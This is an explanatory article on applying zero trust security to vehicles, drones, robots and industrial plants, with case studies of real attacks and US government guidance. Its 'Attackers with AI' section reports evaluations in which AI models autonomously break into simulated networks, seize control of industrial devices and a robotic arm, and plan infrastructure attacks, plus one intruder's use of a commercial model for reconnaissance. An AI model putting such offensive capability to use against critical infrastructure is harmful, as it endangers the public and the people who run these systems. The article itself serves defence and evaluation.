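# Zero trust security for autonomous cyber-physical systems

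## What are zero trust and a cyber-physical system?

Zero trust is a security model for computers and networks. Designers who use it assume that an attacker has already broken in somewhere, so they judge each access request on current evidence, wherever it comes from. A cyber-physical system connects computers, networks and a physical process in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Examples include cars, drones, warehouse robots and automated chemical plants. Zero trust was developed for office networks, where it mostly protects data and a wrongly refused request usually delays someone by a few minutes, whereas wrongly refusing a drone's flight command could make it crash.

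### From the perimeter to zero trust

The older approach, perimeter security, puts the defences at the edge of the network. A firewall (a device that filters traffic by source, destination and type) stands between an organisation's network and the internet, and anyone who gets past it can reach most of what is inside. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010), a report for the research firm Forrester, compared such a network to a sweet with a hard shell and a soft middle, and proposed "zero trust" as the replacement.

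In his main case, the thieves used valid passwords. Philip Cummings worked until 2000 on the help desk of a company that supplied software to three US credit bureaus, where he had access to the clients' passwords. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He set up a laptop that let the ring download reports automatically, and the downloads continued for two years after he left. The US government estimated the damage at about 30,000 stolen identities and at least $2.7 million. The bureaus never noticed the theft, but one of their customers, Ford Motor Credit, did when it looked at its bills. Stronger perimeter defenses would not have helped much, because the requests came in under a customer's account.

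Kindervag had four objections to perimeter trust. Nobody can reliably tell which side of a firewall to trust. People who claim to "trust but verify" mostly don't verify. Malicious insiders often already hold positions of trust. And trust is the wrong notion for packets, the units in which networks carry data, because a packet contains only claims about its sender, which may be forged. He proposed securing all access regardless of location, giving each user the least privilege the job needs, and inspecting and logging all traffic, including internal traffic.

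The idea of zero trust is older than the term. In 2004, the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, argued against relying on the perimeter. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Gambo and Almulhem, 2025), a review of ten years of research, also mentions a 2007 authentication protocol for vehicle networks in which the cars did not rely on public or private networks and servers. Academic interest stayed low until 2020, and then the number of publications nearly doubled each year. Gambo and Almulhem attribute this growth to remote work, cloud computing, high-profile cyberattacks and government policy.

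That policy included *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets out the principles and reference design that most later work uses. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes example systems that NIST has since built from it with 24 collaborators. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) still takes its two slogans, "never trust, always verify" and "assume breach", from the 2020 document, but it aims its advice at office-style computing and leaves industrial equipment to possible later updates.

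### The seven tenets and one request

In plain words, the NIST tenets are these:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource that needs protection. That includes small sensing devices and systems that send instructions to actuators.
2. All communication needs protection, wherever the two ends sit. A request from inside the building must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
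3. Permission covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs. Permission for one resource never carries over to another.
4. The rules take account of current circumstances: who is asking, from which device, with what software, at what time, and whether the behaviour looks unusual.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices. A device with a known weakness may lose some or all of its connections.
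6. Checks on identity and permission come before access, and they recur while access lasts.
7. The organisation gathers as much information as it can about devices, networks and traffic, and uses it to improve the rules.

Rose and colleagues present the list as an ideal and accept that an organisation may not achieve all of it. Even the third tenet allows the check on a requester to have happened "sometime recently" rather than immediately before the session.

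In a zero trust system, three components control access to resources. The policy engine decides whether to allow a request, and the policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the path between requester and resource. Together they form the policy decision point. The third component, the policy enforcement point, sits on that path and lets traffic through or blocks it.

Suppose a personnel officer tries to open the staff database from a company laptop. A small program on the laptop, the agent, catches the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine runs what NIST calls a trust algorithm, which compares the request with records of the officer's identity and privileges, the laptop's expected and observed state (operating system, patches, installed software), the database's minimum requirements, and reports of current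 attacks. The engine then approves or denies the request and logs the result.

If access is approved, the administrator configures a channel between the agent and a gateway directly in front of the database. Its instructions, which may include a network address, a port number and a session key, travel over a control network separate from the one that carries the data. The agent and the gateway, which together form the enforcement point, connect and start exchanging encrypted data only after this setup. The channel closes when the work is done, or earlier if the administrator ends it, for example because the officer failed to reauthenticate.

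The gateway marks a trust boundary, a line that data or commands may cross only under an enforced rule. Its position matters because an enforcement point has no control over what happens behind it. Rose and colleagues use the example of an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and then move around the departure area, where everyone counts as screened. They call such an area an implicit trust zone and advise shrinking it by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to the thing it protects. In a machine, the boundary can even run inside a single computer, between partitions, which are compartments with their own memory, processor time and permitted channels.

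### The trust that remains

The name "zero trust" is misleading if taken literally, because somebody has to rely on the policy engine for it to decide anything. Rose and colleagues claim only to reduce uncertainty in access decisions, and say that nobody can eliminate it.

Zero trust still relies on a trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claims to hold. For the staff database, this includes the engine, the administrator, the gateway and the service that issues digital identities. An attacker who takes over the administrator can open paths that the rules forbid, and so can a careless or dishonest employee with the right to edit those rules. The engine also needs accurate information, because a false record of a laptop's condition can lead to a bad decision even when the engine works correctly.

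Some of these parts are also single points of failure, so losing just one of them stops the whole system. If an attack or an operator's mistake makes the engine or the administrator unreachable, an entire organisation may be unable to work. NIST suggests running copies in several places, which helps with outages but also gives an attacker more targets if each copy can approve requests by itself.

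Zero trust also has limits when credentials are stolen. An attacker with a personnel officer's credentials and laptop may still read the staff database, because the officer is allowed to. Zero trust should, however, stop the attacker from reaching the payroll server if the officer has no business there. It therefore confines the damage and makes clear which parts the system's security depends on. Engineers can examine, log and audit a short list of trusted parts, which they could not do if they trusted everything inside the building.

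### The control loop

NIST uses the term operational technology for programmable equipment that interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do. Operational technology overlaps heavily with cyber-physical systems, and controlling access to it can have physical consequences.

The example from here on is an invented small survey drone with ordinary parts. It has a GPS receiver, inertial sensors (which measure rotation and acceleration), a camera, a radio link to a human operator, a flight controller, motors and a mission computer. The mission computer runs a learned vision model, which is software trained on example images rather than programmed with written rules. The model picks out the features to survey, and the mission computer chooses where to fly next. Each of these parts is a component, meaning a part that an attacker can compromise separately.

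The drone stays up by repeating four steps:

- **Sensors** measure. The inertial sensors report quickly, but a position computed from them alone drifts. GPS reports less often and does not drift in that way.
- **The estimator**, a program on the flight controller, merges the readings into a best guess of position, speed and tilt.
- **The controller**, also on the flight controller, compares the guess with the desired state and computes a correction.
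- **Actuators**, here the motors, apply the correction. The drone moves, and the sensors measure the result.

On a small drone, the fastest part of this loop typically runs hundreds of times a second. Each round must finish by a deadline, because a correction is right only for the moment the controller computed it for.

A toy model shows why lateness is dangerous. Let *e* be the error in the drone's tilt, and let the controller turn the drone back at a rate proportional to that error. If the correction takes effect after a delay τ, then

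de/dt = −k · e(t − τ)

where *k* sets how hard the controller reacts. With no delay, the error simply dies away. With a delay it dies away only while k·τ stays below π/2, roughly 1.57. At exactly that value the correction runs a quarter of a swing behind the error, so it pushes hardest just as the drone passes through level, and carries it equally far to the other side. Beyond that value each swing is larger than the one before. For k = 10 per second the limit is about 0.16 seconds. A delay of 0.05 seconds gives a little overshoot, and one of 0.2 seconds makes the drone unstable. (A real drone also has inertia and slow-starting motors, which usually leave less room than this.)

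Delay alone caused the instability in the unstable case. Every command was correct when the controller computed it, and no message was forged. Delay is therefore a security concern here, as it rarely is for a staff database. Any check on the path between sensor and motor uses up part of the delay that the loop can tolerate, and an attacker may be able to destabilize the loop just by slowing messages down.

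### Faults and attacks, safety and security

A fault is an unintended failure, such as a cracked solder joint or a programming error. An attack is deliberate, and the attacker chooses its timing and target. If each of two sensors fails on one flight in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in 100 million flights. That calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker with a technique that works on one sensor can try it on an identical second one a moment later. Broken sensors also tend to produce odd readings, while an attacker can choose plausible ones.

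Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property and surroundings, whatever the cause. Security is protection against deliberate interference. A machine can be unsafe without any attacker, and a break-in that copies the drone's photographs is a security failure that injures nobody. The two aims usually support each other, but they can conflict. For example, rejecting every message with an expired credential is a sound security rule, but it could make the drone ignore its operator's order to land. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies have this sort of conflict in mind when they write in *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) that applying office zero trust wholesale to physical equipment is neither reasonable nor feasible.

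### What each part of the drone needs

Least privilege gives each component only the access its job needs, so someone must first list those needs. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, 2026) distinguishes three powers that are useful for such a list. People may observe a component's data, the data may influence automatic decisions, or the component may command changes to the machine's state. For instance, the operator's screen can show a GPS position without the flight controller steering by it.

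| Part | Needs from the other parts | Supplies | Power it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver | Nothing | Position and speed, to the flight controller | Influence |
| Inertial sensors | Nothing | Rotation and acceleration, to the flight controller | Influence |
| Camera | Settings and shutter signals from the mission computer | Images, to the mission computer | Influence, through the vision model |
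| Radio | Status from the flight controller; survey results from the mission computer | The operator's orders (take over, return, land), to the flight controller; survey plans, to the mission computer | None of its own; it carries the operator's commands |
| Mission computer with vision model | Images; survey plans; position and tilt from the flight controller | Requests for the next waypoint, to the flight controller; survey results, to the radio | Limited command: waypoints inside the survey area |
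| Flight controller | GPS and inertial readings; waypoint requests; the operator's orders | Thrust commands, to the motors; status, to the radio and mission computer | Command over the motors |
| Motors | Thrust commands from the flight controller | Thrust | None |

Every part also needs electrical power, so a single battery is a single point of failure that access rules cannot remove. The only flight controller is also a single point of failure, and it is part of the trusted computing base.

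Only the flight controller needs to communicate with the motors. The mission computer only needs to request waypoints, and the camera doesn't need to reach the radio. A network that allows other connections between these parts gives them more access than the survey requires.

Following the list exactly does not prevent false measurements. Lotto and colleagues point out that strong evidence of a device's identity or integrity does not establish that its measurement is physically correct. If someone on the ground broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals, the drone's GPS receiver will send the flight controller a false position over a channel that the table allows, even though the receiver's credentials are valid and its software is unaltered.

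## What happens when one compromised part can reach all the others?

Suppose the builder of the survey drone saves weight by connecting all seven of its parts to one shared wire, and every part acts on any correctly formatted message it receives. The motors would then follow a thrust command from the camera as readily as one from the flight controller. Each part can send to six others, which makes 42 one-way connections. The survey needs only 11 of those, but an attacker who controls any one part can use the other 31 as well.

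Removing the 31 doesn't close every route. Someone who takes over the camera might still use it to attack the mission computer, then the flight controller, and so reach the motors. But the attacker now has to break into each part on the way, and a trust boundary at any of those steps could stop the attack.

Attackers have many ways in, so designers assume that some part will be compromised. CISA and its partner agencies list as entry points passwords shared between office and plant, tampered updates from suppliers, and the remote access that operators give to vendors. Intruders then often use tools already installed on the system, which makes them hard to notice.

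### Two cars

For years, carmakers wired cars much like the badly built drone. The usual wiring, called a CAN bus, delivers each message to every connected part. A message has a label for its content, such as wheel speed, but no sender's address and no proof of origin. In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, Koscher and colleagues (2010) plugged a laptop into a production car's diagnostic port and sent their own messages. They could stop the engine, disable the brakes, or brake individual wheels, whatever the driver did with the pedals.

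That car did have separate buses, one for critical parts such as the engine and brakes and another for less critical parts. But some parts were connected to both, including the unit that provided the car's cellular link. The researchers used the less critical bus to load their own software onto this unit, which then passed their messages to the critical bus.

*Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway et al., 2011), from the same research group, reports taking over a car remotely, through Bluetooth and through its cellular link. This answers the objection that anyone who can reach the diagnostic port can also cut a brake hose, because neither attack requires physical access to the car.

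The best-known case came four years later. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Miller and Valasek (2015) describe how they got into a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment unit, which had a cellular connection and a service that took commands from the carrier's network without a password. The unit's main processor could send messages to the brakes and steering only through a second chip in the same unit, which was connected to both of the car's buses. That chip could have served as a trust boundary, but it accepted new software from the main processor without checking who had written it. Miller and Valasek replaced the chip's software so that it sent whatever messages they chose.

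The researchers cut power to the Jeep's wheels from a house miles away while a *Wired* journalist drove it on a highway. They also disabled the brakes at low speed. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse, so at least one limit inside the car still held. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for a software update, and the carrier, Sprint, blocked the attack traffic inside its own network. The block also protected owners who never installed the update, but it left the cars dependent on a network boundary that a phone company maintained.

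### A plant's safety controllers

Chemical plants usually have two sets of controllers. One runs the process. The other, the safety instrumented system, shuts the plant down if it detects dangerous pressures or temperatures. The second set protects the plant if the first fails, but an attacker who controls both can create a dangerous condition and prevent the shutdown.

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia gained remote access to an engineering workstation, which engineers use to program the plant's safety system. From there they reached the safety controllers and tried to load their own code into them. The security company FireEye investigated the attack and described it that December. Researchers call the malware Triton or Trisis, and CISA lists it among malware built specifically for industrial equipment.

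Two boundaries failed. The workstation that could reprogram the safety system should have been unreachable from the rest of the plant's network, but it wasn't. The controllers also had a physical key switch that blocks reprogramming in its normal position, but someone had left it in the programming position.

The plant shut down safely anyway. Each controller had redundant processors that compared their code, and when the comparison failed, the controllers stopped the process. FireEye thought the intruders had triggered this by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. It is less clear how they first got into the plant. In an indictment unsealed in 2022, the US Department of Justice charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute with the attack.

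The comparison between processors was meant to catch broken hardware. It happened to catch an intruder too, probably because the intruder made a mistake. A more careful intruder might have loaded matching code into all the processors.

### Robots in radio range of each other

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth link that owners use to connect Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. The flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The link was encrypted, but the keys were built into the robots' software and Makris had published them in July, so anyone within Bluetooth range could pass as an authorised user. The set-up program ran with full control over the robot's computer and didn't check what it received, so an attacker could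 use the Wi-Fi settings to take over the whole computer.

The researchers said the flaw was "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could look for others nearby and take them over without human help. But the demonstration attack they published only rebooted a robot. They had first contacted Unitree in May, and by their account the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

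A year later there was a little more evidence about spread. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes a different route into the G1 humanoid, found by Olivier Laflamme. The robot gave out its Bluetooth key only in an encrypted form that Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. But the service decrypted it for any logged-in customer, without checking whether that customer owned the robot. In zero trust terms, the policy decision point verified the customer's identity but not whether they were entitled to the key.

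Laflamme showed that one compromised G1 could attack another, but he tested this on two robots in one room. Nobody has shown how far an infection would spread through a warehouse. Unitree added the ownership check by early August 2026, but the flaws in the robot's own Bluetooth software are harder to fix. Laflamme also warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). The G1 therefore had no effective boundary between its Bluetooth link and the function that keeps it from walking into people.

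### The Boeing 737 MAX

A single part with too much influence can cause a catastrophe even when nobody is attacking. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

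On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times. All 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after one of its sensors began to report a false angle shortly after take-off, killing 157. In its 2020 report on the aircraft, the US House transportation committee also blamed weak oversight by the regulator and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react.

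Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the tail further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. The comparison requires a second sensor, but the limits on what MCAS may do would have helped even with one. The survey drone has one GPS receiver, and its flight controller has the same problem whether that receiver is broken or someone is feeding it false signals.

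### Attacks on dams, pumps and refrigerators

Most of the well-documented physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 needed much less skill than the Jeep hack. In April 2025, someone opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, through an internet-connected control panel that had a weak password, and water ran out for about four hours before anyone noticed. Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit around 30 wind and solar sites in Poland. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, found that they got in through remote-access devices that didn't require a second login factor. The attackers damaged control equipment and cut the sites' communication with the grid operator, but the sites kept generating power.

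On 26 and 27 July 2026, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota and forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). The attackers connected directly over the internet to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, and locked out the operators by changing the PLCs' passwords and network addresses.

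*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert that the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency issued on 30 July, lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects of attacks on programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The damage depended partly on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

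It is less certain who carried out the Minnesota attack than many headlines suggest. The July alert names no country or group. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) blames actors affiliated with Iran for attacks on the same make of controller, but the FBI last updated that April advisory on 22 July, before the Minnesota attack. Turan (2026), in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*, cites media reports that officials suspected Iran but had reached no definitive conclusion, and were considering whether the attackers had disguised themselves. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, reports that a memo to the water industry also mentioned Iran without direct evidence. Two groups with Iranian links claimed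 responsibility in August, but such groups have reason to claim attacks even if they didn't carry them out. Iranian involvement seems likely given the April advisory, but these official alerts don't establish it for Minnesota.

In October 2026, attackers raised refrigerators and freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets to as much as 50°C overnight, which spoiled food and started fires, according to The Korea Times' *Hackers heat French supermarket fridges, sparking fires and spoiling food* (2026). One control panel typically manages all the cold storage in a shop, and maintenance companies can reach it over the internet. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, said the affected units ran outdated firmware (the software built into a device). ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* quotes a shop manager who thought the attack began at about 11 pm. His staff found out at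 4 am, when a delivery driver saw a stock room flooded by sprinklers that the heat had set off.

Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* reports that the attackers used the remote defrost function. Defrosting is a legitimate command, so a login check alone wouldn't help once an attacker had a valid login or a way around it. A simple timer in each refrigerator that ended any defrost after a fixed period would probably have saved much of the food, even with the control panel fully compromised. The published accounts again leave it unclear who was responsible. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* links to a story whose headline says France blames Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but its own text mentions only suspected ties.

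Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) relays a newspaper report of another incident, a four-day outage at a British plant in July 2026. The energy minister confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator", but the link to Iran rests on the newspaper's sources. Nobody has published how the attackers got in, so we don't know which boundary failed.

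### Attackers with AI

AI systems can now find some of these paths by themselves, at least in tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated network called Cooling Tower, where the test is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack in April 2026. The model got stuck in the office-computing sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Soon afterwards, a newer version of the same model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

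The attackers in those attempts already had access to the network, and nobody was defending it. AISI's later and harder test, Zero Energy, simulates a company office network, despite its name. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off and, again, no human defenders, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the attacking model reach protected internal services by making its connections look as if they came from inside the network. This shows the weakness of trusting a request because of where it seems to come from, which zero trust is meant to avoid.

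Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an exercise in which the consultancy Booz Allen had AI models attack a laboratory imitation of a factory, with hundreds of devices, real industrial controllers and a robotic arm. The models met all eight attack objectives. In the last, they took control of the arm and moved it, though they had to pause for human approval before any physical action. In one test, a model found a gateway with open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Anyone who controlled that gateway could send commands to all 14 devices and falsify the operators' screens at the same time.

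In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to break in at the network's edge and start working among the controllers. Staff would have had very little time to notice the intruder and respond. Firewalls and network segmentation slowed the models, but the models often found a way around them. In one run, a local setting on a motor blocked a remote start. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer might, so the main difference was how fast they worked.

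There is less evidence from real attacks. The industrial security company Dragos reported that an intruder used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations and identify a water-management interface as a route to the control systems. Help Net Security says there was no evidence that the intruder reached them. Nobody has publicly attributed the water attacks or the British outage to AI.

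Another company, Frenos, asked 10 models to plan attacks on water and power systems. The three best produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The plans relied on information that Frenos supplied, and some left out necessary steps or assumed access that the model didn't have. Frenos and Booz Allen both sell security services, so their results deserve some extra caution.

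### Entry points, paths and missing boundaries

| Case | Entry point | Path to the physical effect | Missing or failed boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Cellular link | Entertainment unit, second chip, vehicle buses | Chip accepted software from anyone; parts on the bus couldn't verify senders |
| Triton, 2017 | Unclear | Engineering workstation, safety controllers | Workstation within reach of intruders; key left in the programming position |
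| Unitree robots, 2025 | Bluetooth | Wi-Fi set-up program, whole robot | Published keys built into the robots; no partition around the set-up program |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | None (faulty sensor) | MCAS, horizontal tail | No comparison of sensors; no adequate limit on repeated commands |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Internet | Control panel, valve | Weak password |
| Polish wind and solar sites, 2025 | Remote-access devices | Control equipment, link to the grid operator | No second login factor |
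| US water systems, 2026 | Internet | PLCs, pumps and valves | No protected gateway in front of the PLCs |
| French supermarkets, 2026 | Internet | Control panel, all the shop's refrigerators | Outdated firmware; apparently no local limit on heating |
| Booz Allen laboratory, 2026 | Edge of the test network | Gateway, 14 devices | One gateway with standing access to every device |

In several of these cases, the attackers entered through a part included for convenience, such as remote maintenance, music or Wi-Fi set-up. Its designers had little reason to treat it as a safety component, but it could reach one. In the dam and the water systems, there was almost no path between the entry point and the equipment, because the exposed device controlled the equipment directly.

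The table can't show how often such attacks happen. Researchers choose targets partly by price. The robotics security specialist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that they focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Attacks stopped at a boundary rarely make the news. Others may be mistaken for ordinary breakdowns because, as CISA points out, industrial equipment often keeps few logs.

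Even for the water attacks, the counts measure different things. The FBI had reports from at least seven states, while CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) cites unnamed sources who put the number at a dozen. CISA counted more than 100 exposed systems that attackers targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026), but those systems weren't necessarily damaged. The 30 or so Minnesota systems aren't independent events, since one campaign hit them all within two days. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many similar systems were exposed, how many attacks were attempted, and how many of those failed.

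## How do zero-trust rules change inside a vehicle, robot or plant?

NIST's tenets suit an office best, where people can answer login prompts, laptops have spare computing power, equipment is replaced every few years and the network is nearly always available. A pump controller or a flight controller may have none of these advantages. The tenets still make sense for such machines, but several have to be applied quite differently. Engineers often have to meet them with equipment placed around the machine because the machine can't meet them itself.

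### The seven tenets in a machine

The first tenet treats every device and data source as a resource that needs protection, so owners must know what they have. On an office network, they can find devices by scanning, which sends a message to each network address and waits for an answer. CISA warns that a scan can take an old industrial device offline, and recommends listening to existing traffic instead. In a plant, a resource can also be a single data point inside a PLC. CISA describes permissions at this level, which could let a maintenance program read a tank's pressure but not change its pressure limit.

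The second tenet requires all communication to be protected, yet most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, according to CISA. Several industrial protocols have secure versions, but owners often leave them switched off so that old and new equipment can work together. For a device that can't use a secure version, CISA suggests a gateway that sends its messages through a protected tunnel. The gateway should be close to the device, because anyone who connects to the unprotected wire between them can send commands. Protection also serves a different purpose than it does in an office. Proof of origin usually matters more than secrecy, because a forged thrust command could crash the drone, while reading one would gain an attacker little.

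The third tenet, permission for one resource and one session, does not fit a control loop well. The drone's flight controller sends thrust commands from take-off to landing, so checking each one with a policy engine makes little sense. Instead, the builder decides once, during design, that only the flight controller may command the motors. Per-session permission still works for occasional visitors, such as a vendor who gets access to a turbine for one maintenance window. Least privilege is easier to define than in an office, because the drone's camera needs the same two connections on every flight, while an employee's needs change with every project.

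The fourth tenet makes the rules depend on current circumstances, and the useful ones here are mostly physical. The drone could accept new software only when it is on the ground with its motors off. But it relies on sensors to detect that it is on the ground, and an attacker who can falsify their readings may be able to unlock the update function in mid-air. A plug that someone must physically remove before take-off would be harder to spoof.

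The fifth tenet also requires owners to monitor the condition of their devices. In an office, they install monitoring software, called an agent, on each one. Many embedded devices (small computers built into equipment) have no room for an agent, and installing one may void the warranty. As a lighter alternative, CISA suggests watching processor load, memory use, new processes and configuration changes. These devices rarely change, so any change is worth checking. An office can disconnect a laptop with a known weakness until someone patches it, perhaps the same afternoon, but a plant may have to wait for its next planned shutdown to patch a device. Until then, CISA advises owners to isolate the device more tightly, watch it more closely and filter out traffic that would exploit the weakness.

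The sixth tenet requires identity checks before and during access. A device such as a motor can't enter a code from a phone as a person would. A newer device can instead prove its identity with a cryptographic key stored in its hardware, but an older one may have nowhere to store a key. CISA accepts that some owners can require a second login factor only at the jump host, a hardened computer that every remote session must pass through.

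Repeating the check also requires a decision point that the machine can reach. Croteau, Landis and Srinivasan point out in *Zero Trust at Sea* that ships often lack a reliable link to shore, and that strict enforcement can then disrupt mission-critical functions. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Justin Chin of Ping Identity, which sells identity software, recommends registering contractors locally in advance so that they can still log in when a site loses its connection. The survey drone likewise needs its rules on board, because it will eventually fly behind a hill and lose its radio link. But its information can go out of date while the link is down. If the owner withdraws an operator's credential during that time, the drone will go on accepting it until the link returns or the credential expires.

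Under the seventh tenet, the organisation collects information and uses it to improve the rules. Industrial equipment keeps few logs, but its traffic is so regular that deviations stand out. CISA describes two ways to find them. The first builds a statistical model of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when behaviour deviates from it. The learning period has to include every mode of operation, because otherwise the system may flag an emergency shutdown as an attack. The second checks behaviour against a written specification of what is valid, much as simple safety systems do. Message timing also helps. If wheel-speed readings arrive twice as often as they should, someone may be forging half of them.

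Improving the rules takes longer in a plant than in an office. CISA wants changes to zero trust policy to go through the same formal review as any other change to the plant, including a safety review and a full backup before and after. Chin suggests running a new gateway in monitoring-only mode at first, so operators can see which legitimate commands it would block before it blocks any.

### Zones, devices and programs

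How much of this is practical depends on whether the boundary runs between the zones of a plant, the devices on one machine, or the programs on one chip.

Plant zones are the most similar to an office network. The computers at their edges are often ordinary servers and firewalls, many requests come from people, and a one-second delay usually does no harm. In a drinking-water system, for example, one boundary might separate the email servers from the operators' workstations, and another might separate those workstations from the pump controllers. Most data only needs to flow outwards. A data diode, whose hardware passes data in only one direction, can let the office read pump speeds without being able to send commands back. CISA also recommends that each zone be able to keep working when it loses its connection to the others, which rules out a design where the pumps need permission from a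 distant policy engine.

Security checks inside a single machine have less time and computing power available. The boundary is typically a small gateway chip with a fixed list of which part may send which message. The second chip in the Jeep could have served this purpose if it had refused unsigned software. Wiring can also partly replace authentication. If the only wire to the drone's motors comes from the flight controller, there is no need to check who sent a thrust command. This adds no delay, but it gives no protection once an attacker controls the flight controller or can reach the wire.

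On one chip there may be no network to guard, and the enforcement point is the operating system's core, which controls each program's access to memory and to other programs. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills Software, which sells such operating systems, says in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Trusted computing for national defense* that zero trust in embedded systems includes giving each application only the access and communication its job requires. The drone's mission computer needs this because its vision model, camera software and waypoint planner share a processor. Some of that code will probably be open-source software that the builder didn't write and hasn't fully checked. Hasan, Amundson and Hardin, in *Zero Trust Design and Assurance Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider zero trust well suited to systems containing such software because it doesn't rely on a traditional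 perimeter.

A boundary at one of these scales does little to protect the others. The Norwegian dam needed a gateway between the internet and its control panel. Perfectly separating the programs inside the panel would not have stopped someone who logged in with a weak password. The Unitree robots needed separation inside the computer, because their Wi-Fi set-up program ran with full control of it. A firewall around the warehouse would not have detected a Bluetooth message from a robot two metres away.

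### What US guidance asks, and where it stops

In a July 2025 directive, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, required its components to reach at least "target level" zero trust everywhere, including in control systems. Its *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, released that November, sets out the details. The document lists 105 activities, 84 at target level and 21 at advanced level, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*. The first activity is an inventory of users.

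Together, the target activities should prevent an intruder from moving from one part of the environment to another. The advanced activities add defences that adapt to new threats, and the department accepts that some of these may not be feasible soon. Owners can drop a target activity that doesn't apply to their system if they document why. For instance, a standalone system may have no way to receive reports of current threats.

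The document has two limitations for a machine like the drone. It assumes that whoever carries out the activities will keep process control and safety at an acceptable level, but it doesn't prescribe how, which is arguably the hardest part of the job. It also relies on physical security. For example, access to an operator's panel can depend partly on a locked door. A survey drone lands in open fields without that protection, and the department warns that its cybersecurity controls may not stop someone who gets physical access.

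The guidance covers the electricity supply to a weapon but not the systems inside it, such as targeting and firing. The department promised separate guidance for those. In December 2025, Randy Resnick of its zero trust office expected a second edition of the department's zero trust strategy around March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025). SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent* lists weapons among the systems the second edition was to cover.

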